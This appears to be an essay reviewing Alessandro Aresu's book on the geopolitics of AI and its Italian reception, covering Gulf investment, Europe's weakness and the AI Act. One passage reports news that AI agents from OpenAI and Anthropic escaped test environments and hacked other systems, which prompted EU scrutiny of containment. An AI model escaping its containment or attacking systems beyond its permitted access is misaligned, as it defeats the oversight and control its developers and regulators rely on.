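The Gulf monarchies have money and energy but few of the companies or engineers needed for AI, so they are buying their way into the supply chain. Falasca's review for the Euro-Gulf Information Centre gives this part of the 2024 book a good deal of space. He points to the partnership between Microsoft and G42, Abu Dhabi's AI company, and to Saudi and Emirati investment in the supply of AI chips. He contrasts Gulf governments, which can decide quickly and pay at once, with Europe, where policies are fragmented and investment is limited. MGX, one of the funds behind OpenAI's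 Stargate project, is also from Abu Dhabi.

Falasca sees the Gulf states as a bridge between East and West, increasingly working with Chinese partners as well as American ones. Aresu sounded more doubtful when Reda asked him about smaller countries. He said that even states with as much capital as the Gulf monarchies find it very hard not to take sides. In his account, countries that have left their defence to the United States for decades cannot simply align with China or do as they please, and their freedom depends on their people, companies and military strength. The chip trade supports his view, because the Gulf's data centres need Nvidia's processors and the US government decides whether to license the sale. Abu Dhabi can invest in the industry and still need that approval.

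### Europe after the digital revolution

Aresu is harshest about Europe. When Reda asked whether it could still play a significant role, he said no. The headline of his October 2024 interview with Startmag ruled out the EU as a "third pole" of AI between America and China.

Aresu's argument starts with population. Asia has billions of people, many of them now well educated, and established electronics supply chains. Europe has a few hundred million people and has not made smartphones in any serious way since Apple "killed" Nokia. It has no company like Samsung, no equivalent of Taiwan's network of schools and factories, and none of India's low costs. He told Reda that it would be a kind of racism to assume that Europeans must nevertheless matter as much as everyone else.

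The other half of the argument is that American investors financed innovative companies, while European capital went into property and safer businesses. Testoni found the same complaint in the 2024 book, where Aresu writes that Europe lacks people willing to put their fortunes into long-term bets. Europe fell far behind in cloud computing (renting computing power over the internet), and the companies that won the earlier digital business now have the cash and data centres for AI. Aresu concludes that Europeans, having lost the digital revolution, are the losers of the AI phase as well.

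Recent investment complicates this a little. According to the AI Index, investment in Europe exceeded $19 billion in 2024, twice the Chinese total and 60% more than the year before. If money were decisive, Europe should be ahead of China. Aresu's case against Europe therefore depends more on its lack of large technology companies and factories than on a shortage of capital in any one year.

### Can Europe rule by regulation?

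Many Europeans hoped that rules would make up for the missing companies. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way foreign firms adapt their products to EU law so they can sell there, then follow the same standards everywhere because it is easier. Aresu told Reda that the theory is wrong and a waste of time. Because Europe grows more slowly than other regions and its share of the world market is shrinking, companies have less reason to let it guide their choices. In his preface, he wrote that no "power of rules" can exist without business, financial, military and technological strength.

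The point about market share is weaker than it sounds, because a company deciding whether to comply compares its European earnings with the cost of compliance, and Europe can be worth that cost even while other markets grow faster. Aresu has also wavered over how much damage the rules do. In 2024 he told Reda that they would deepen Europe's decline wherever they burdened its industry, but in 2025 he told Making Pharma Industry that the strategy was "not necessarily harmful, but pointless".

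Testoni accepts most of his diagnosis. She reports that the book describes Europe as backward, short of industrial capacity and held back by a regulatory "obsession" that leaves investors uncertain, and comments "all true". Her footnote for that passage leads to Gina Raimondo's remark, though an American commerce secretary was not a neutral judge of European rules for American companies. But Testoni, writing as an EU citizen, does not accept that Europe should therefore change course. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, sorts systems by the risk they pose to people's safety and rights, and bans or restricts uses such as some kinds of biometric surveillance. She replies that an ethical and prudent approach "is not negotiable", even though it may well slow Europe down.

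Her reply does not depend on the Brussels effect. If the law is meant to protect people in Europe from certain uses of AI, it can succeed without other countries copying it. Aresu objects to using rules as a strategy for gaining power, and says much less about using them to protect people.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to test both positions. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, it can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked both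 companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such testing outside the law.

If the investigations go ahead, "pointless" will be too strong a word. They could even produce a Brussels effect. A company can switch off a feature for European users alone, but it tests a new model before release for all its markets together, so stricter containment demanded by Brussels would probably protect people elsewhere too. That depends on the Commission winning the argument about research, and on companies complying rather than delaying or withholding their models in Europe.

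Fines would not reduce Europe's dependence, however. OpenAI could pay one and European businesses would still use its models, mostly in data centres owned by American cloud companies. Restricting access would hurt OpenAI more, but it would also take the model away from those businesses. France's Mistral offers some of them an alternative, but it too relies on Nvidia's chips. The more hospitals and ministries need a foreign model, the harder it becomes for the Commission to restrict access, which is its strongest power. This is a problem for Testoni as well as for Aresu's opponents in Brussels, since the protection she wants depends on a regulator that is able to use that power.

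### Niches and talent

Aresu's own advice is more modest than building a European rival to Nvidia. He told Reda that Europe should identify the industrial niches where nobody has clearly overtaken it, such as advanced electronics, industrial gases and chemicals, and support them with more investment and lighter regulation. It should also digitalise its traditional industries and learn from unlikely successes like Lidl, the German supermarket chain that built a cloud business. Two years later he told Giornale di Brescia that Europe no longer makes any frontier processors or memory, and that the crisis in its car industry threatens its good position in power electronics, the chips that control electric current. But it still has ASML and its suppliers, which he considers the most important machinery business in the world.

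He also wants Europe to train and attract more people, and admires DeepMind for having bet on European talent. He thinks the bet remains a good one even though Google bought the company. DeepMind is an odd example for a policy of European strength, because the profits and the final decisions went to California. Aresu says that Europe cannot be a magnet for talent without competitive companies, and that more talented people leave Italy than move there. Better universities would help graduates, but without European companies to hire those graduates, the universities could help Google more than Europe.

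ASML is the better example, since rivals cannot buy it as easily or do without its machines. But it also shows how little political freedom a niche can bring, since the Netherlands gave way to American pressure over ASML's sales to China. The Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence, and ASML depends on it for some components, including the light source that its subsidiary Cymer develops in San Diego.

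## How does the book treat warnings about AI, and how did Italian readers judge it?

Most of the book is about chips, talent and capital, but Feltrinelli's description of it, which newitalianbooks carries in English, begins with the risk that AI, "humanity's ultimate invention", will drive its creators to extinction or replace them. The phrase recalls the British mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first machine cleverer than people would be the last invention they ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Researchers now call this the alignment problem, or how to make AI act on human needs and values. Feltrinelli lists alignment among the ideas in the debate, then asks which companies are behind it all. The rest of the description is mostly about people like Huang and the contest between the United States and China.

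Aresu makes a similar turn in his interviews. When the conversation reaches catastrophe, he talks mainly about who benefits from the fear of it.

### Who gains from the apocalypse?

Reda quoted the book's line that Silicon Valley's bets "rhyme" with the dreams and nightmares of men like Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and asked how far such stories had shaped what companies and governments do. Aresu replied that companies use apocalyptic thinking to draw attention away from all the other problems, because one gigantic danger can hide the rest. A company can then say "don't disturb me, or the world will end," as he put it, and present itself as the only one that knows how to deal with the danger.

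In his preface to *Il nuovo fuoco* that spring, Aresu had already complained that scenarios of computers seizing control stifled discussion of AI and left too little room for talent. He was just as impatient with promises about AI. He opened the preface with an electric toothbrush labelled "A.I.", which the software executive Marc Benioff had posted online to ask when the hype would peak. He also recalled that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s because it would attract more funding than "automata theory".

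Aresu does see some use in the frightening images. He told Reda that a data centre looks a little like science fiction, with machines that consume electricity and water and hardly a human being inside. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls these machines "digital brains inside large computers". Someone who watches a film about them may at least remember that digital life runs on energy. Aresu's concession applies to the settings of these films and does not extend to their plots, in which the machines turn on people.

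He was blunter in 2025, when Making Pharma Industry asked him about likely scenarios. He said the Silicon Valley crowd would keep naming "decisive dates", such as 2027, "with the sole aim of making money", and would be fairly successful.

Some of this suspicion is reasonable. A chief executive who warns that his next model could be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it will be powerful. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published a 20,000-word essay on AI's imminent risks in January 2026, and his company kept building the technology. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. That November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and, according to The Next Web, accused it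 of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Safety researchers also signed, so it is possible to distrust the companies and still believe AI is dangerous.

A motive for giving a warning doesn't make the warning false. Aresu accepts Nvidia's case for computing power, though it is self-interested, because events have so far supported it. He could judge warnings about AI in the same way, by asking whether an AI system could escape control and what the evidence is, but he did not do so with Reda or with Making Pharma Industry.

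Companies can also profit from reassuring people about AI. Santucci's *Rallentare?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 most of the technology industry was asking for AI development to slow down, while Nvidia and Meta urged the opposite. Nvidia sells the hardware for AI development, so a reader who discounts Amodei's fears because he has something to sell should discount Huang's confidence for the same reason.

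Some of the people who issue warnings also invite outside limits on their own work. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Signatories who own shares in their employers could lose money from a slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton, who has an important role in Aresu's book, left Google in 2023 so he could speak about the dangers without worrying about the effect on the company.

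Some forecasters with no product to sell also defend the date 2027. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every forecaster expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow progress substantially. Until then, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which is a narrow basis for such a large revision. They may well be wrong, but greed does not explain their forecast. Forecasts with specific dates also predate the current boom. Testoni recounts from Aresu's book that in 2005, long before anyone could raise billions of dollars for a language model, Ray Kurzweil predicted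 that people and machines would merge around 2040.

Aresu comes closest to the alignment problem in the pages on ethics, which Perulli admired. According to Perulli, Aresu attacks the crude way in which AI companies and theorists discuss ethics, values and the future of society, and says they understand nothing of Machiavelli on the relation between a prince, his power and the people. This is a useful objection to the usual definition of alignment, because "human values" leaves open whose values they are. A system that faithfully obeyed its owner would be safe for the owner but might be very dangerous for everyone else. However, the objection adds a second problem without helping to solve the first, which is how to make a machine obey anyone, as both the prince and the people would need it to do if they were to rule through it.

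### What can governments do?

Reda first asked whether countries were ready for such a radical change and where the main gaps in AI governance lay. Aresu answered with his theory of political capitalism but did not name any gaps. He ended by asking how a government should educate its citizens and whether countries can work together while they compete.

Aresu's preface partly addresses what would make an international agreement on dangerous AI effective. He allows that countries can discuss rules in multilateral settings, but thinks such talks will be effective only if they come from strong countries. By that reasoning, a treaty to slow AI down would need the support of the United States and China, and European signatures would count for little. Aresu uses the point to criticise Europe and doesn't discuss what the two powers might agree on.

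### The problems Perulli missed

Aresu refuses to let talk of the apocalypse distract him from other problems, but Perulli thought the book left out several of them. In his review for doppiozero in November 2024, Perulli called the book "important" but regretted that it did not discuss the fear that generative AI will deepen inequality and spread disinformation, with serious political effects. He also regretted the absence of critics of AI's consumption of natural resources, such as Kate Crawford, whose *Atlas of AI* appeared in Italian as *Né intelligente né artificiale*.

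Perulli attributes these gaps to Aresu's sophisticated technological optimism, which he then corrects to technological "realism". He thinks this outlook comes from Aresu's philosophical training, and finds it odd in someone who knows Max Weber and Karl Polanyi so well, because both wrote critically about capitalism's effects on society.

For inequality and disinformation, Perulli relies on a 2024 article in *PNAS Nexus* by a large group of scholars, led by Valerio Capraro and including the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu. Perulli's summary is more one-sided than the article, in which Capraro and his colleagues argued that generative AI could reduce some inequalities as well as worsen others. His complaint is still fair, because the book can't weigh the two effects if it hardly mentions them.

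Aresu's answers to Reda partly address the objection about resources. Few writers on AI emphasize water, copper and electricity as much as he does. But he treats them as things a company has to obtain, whereas Crawford asks how obtaining them harms other people. A town that competes with a data centre for water appears in Aresu's account only as part of the supply chain, if it appears at all.

On inequality, he told Reda that the relation between capital and labour was one of the two truly political questions in the industry, but he did not say who was gaining, who was losing or what should change. He seems to have gone further in a more recent podcast by the Italian producer Chora Media. According to an automatic summary by Lara Translate, he said that how the pie is distributed matters as well as how much it grows, discussed the fear of a "ghost GDP", in which output rises while wages fall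 and the middle class shrinks, and wanted the state to intervene. The summary is weak evidence for his exact words, and a later podcast does not change what the book left out, but it suggests that he takes the problem more seriously than Perulli could tell in 2024.

Disinformation does not come up in his answers to Reda at all.

### Call centres and the work of the spirit

Reda also pressed Aresu on jobs, saying that the book paints a worrying picture of work. Aresu replied that he has no specific expertise in the subject, so he had been cautious about it in the book. The only short-term effect he thought very likely was on call centres and customer service. He mentioned programmers as a much-debated case without giving his own view.

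He was more confident about education. Huang, Hassabis, Legg, Li and Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, all benefited from universities and mentors, and he concluded that traditional studies in mathematics, physics, philosophy and literature will remain valuable. He added that Italy's low level of digital skills puts it at a disadvantage. The advice is sensible, but Reda's question was closer to whether a call-centre worker who goes back to college will find a better job, or any job, and the careers of people who built the technology can't show that.

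Aresu then asked what kind of work is worth keeping. He borrowed Weber's term *geistige Arbeit* ("work of the spirit"), the subject of a short 2020 book by Cacciari, and asked which work makes people happy and free. He dreams of never filling in another form, much as Leibniz wanted to be rid of tedious calculation, and he told Reda that hell, in Kafka and in much science fiction, is bureaucracy. According to the podcast summary, he also wants to be rid of invoices and paperwork but keep human contact for himself. This view of automation is attractive for a writer and consultant, but someone whose whole job is processing forms would want to hear about wages first.

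### Musk, Thiel and the politics of the investors

Perulli was most disappointed by the pages on Musk and Thiel. He quotes a passage in which Aresu writes that Musk has enormous cultural and political force that none of his critics can equal, and that American engineering students consistently rank SpaceX and Tesla as their top preferences. Aresu may be right about the students, but Perulli objects that he is giving credit to a man who uses his own platform, X, to support Donald Trump.

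Perulli would have preferred the book to tell a different story about Thiel, who studied at Stanford under the French philosopher René Girard. Girard argued that people want things because they see others wanting them, and that the resulting envy often ends with a crowd turning on a scapegoat. In Perulli's view, Thiel built these ideas into social media, a use that Girard would not have liked. Telling this story would also have brought the book closer to the subject of disinformation, since a platform that rewards envy and outrage helps false stories spread.

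Testoni was more curious about the same group and found the portraits of Thiel, Kurzweil, Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey interesting. She saw in these men a certain hubris, an exaggerated faith in technology as the answer to humanity's problems. Andreessen published a "techno-optimist" manifesto in 2023 promising abundance for everyone. Luckey, who helped invent virtual-reality headsets, attacks the men in suits who run American defence and says that either misfits like him take power or "the Chinese win". Thiel is hostile to state control but supplies technology to the American military and the CIA, and he financed the career of J. D. Vance, now vice-president.

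She calls these men right-wing libertarians and contrasts them with "pure" scientists such as Turing and von Neumann. The contrast is too neat, because von Neumann helped to design the atomic bomb and advised the American government on weapons. But she is right that the libertarians' politics needs more study. She thinks the book brings it out only "between the lines", which is surprising because a libertarian who makes money from military contracts is close to a perfect example of political capitalism, the book's own theory.

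Aresu still tends to treat powerful individuals as parts of a supply chain. In November 2026, Conte (2026) asked him in *Chip, AI e sicurezza nazionale* about Huang's resignation from Nvidia and swift reinstatement amid suspicions of chip smuggling to China, and what the affair revealed about the concentration of technological power in a few founders. Aresu discussed the tension between national security and markets. He later added that the system would seize up without Huang, who negotiates with hundreds of Taiwanese and Korean companies, often over beer and fried chicken. He called this dependence on one person a vulnerability that intelligence services would want to exploit. That danger is real, but Aresu did not address how much power one person should have, which was also part of Conte's question.

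### Who reads it, and what for

The signed reviews available online are few and mostly favourable. Even Perulli, the most critical of the three reviewers, ends by praising the closing pages on Kojève. He repeated his main objection a year later in his review of *La Cina ha vinto*, citing Elias Canetti's *Crowds and Power* to argue that any measure of power should include the masses as well as the people in command.

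Testoni praises the range and authority of Aresu's sources and thinks the book helps Italian readers take a less provincial view. She writes that librarians can teach AI by showing people the latest tools and how to write good prompts, or by explaining how the technology works, how it came about and whose interests are at stake. Visitors who get only the first kind of lesson may adapt to the tools without thinking about them, but the second kind can frustrate people who came to try something out. She wants librarians to combine the two, and recommends Aresu's book for the reflective part.

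Falasca, writing for a think tank on Europe-Gulf relations, calls the book "authoritative and thought-provoking" and finds nothing to criticise. He reads it as a guide to policy and concludes that Europe should invest decisively and work more closely with the Gulf states, whose money would complement Europe's technological potential. He is much more hopeful than Aresu, who sees no significant role for Europe.

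Academics took an early interest in the book. In October 2024 J. C. De Martin, of the Polytechnic of Turin, sent Aresu's Startmag interview to a mailing list on technology and society with the note "to be read and pondered". In April 2025 Mirco Dondi chaired a University of Bologna discussion of the book with Aresu at the city's Archiginnasio library. Aresu also took part in a university debate in Venice with the researcher Mattia Frapporti.

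By 2026 Aresu was speaking to wider audiences. In June he joined the AI panel at la Repubblica's festival in Bologna. The newspaper's *Italian Tech a RepIdee26* (2026) presented the panel's subject as entirely geopolitical. The innovation expert Alec Ross said at the festival that Italy has talented people but they work abroad. Aresu wanted less talk of the algorithm and more of infrastructure, according to La Repubblica's *Intelligenza artificiale, Alec Ross*. In November Giornale di Brescia interviewed him ahead of a talk at Brescia's peace festival.

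Conte introduced him that month as the author of *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale*, although he had published another book since. Aresu told her that *Geopolitica* was the first book to put Nvidia at the centre of the technology industry and its politics. His claim is plausible, since the best-known English books on the company are Tae Kim's *The Nvidia Way*, published in December 2024, and Stephen Witt's *The Thinking Machine*, published in 2025.

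The Italian consulate in Perth invited Aresu to lecture on the geopolitics of AI at the University Club of Western Australia on October 28, 2026. Aise's *La geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* announced the trip as his first visit to Australia. In June 2025 newitalianbooks, which promotes Italian titles to foreign publishers, gave a contact for the book's foreign rights but listed no translation.
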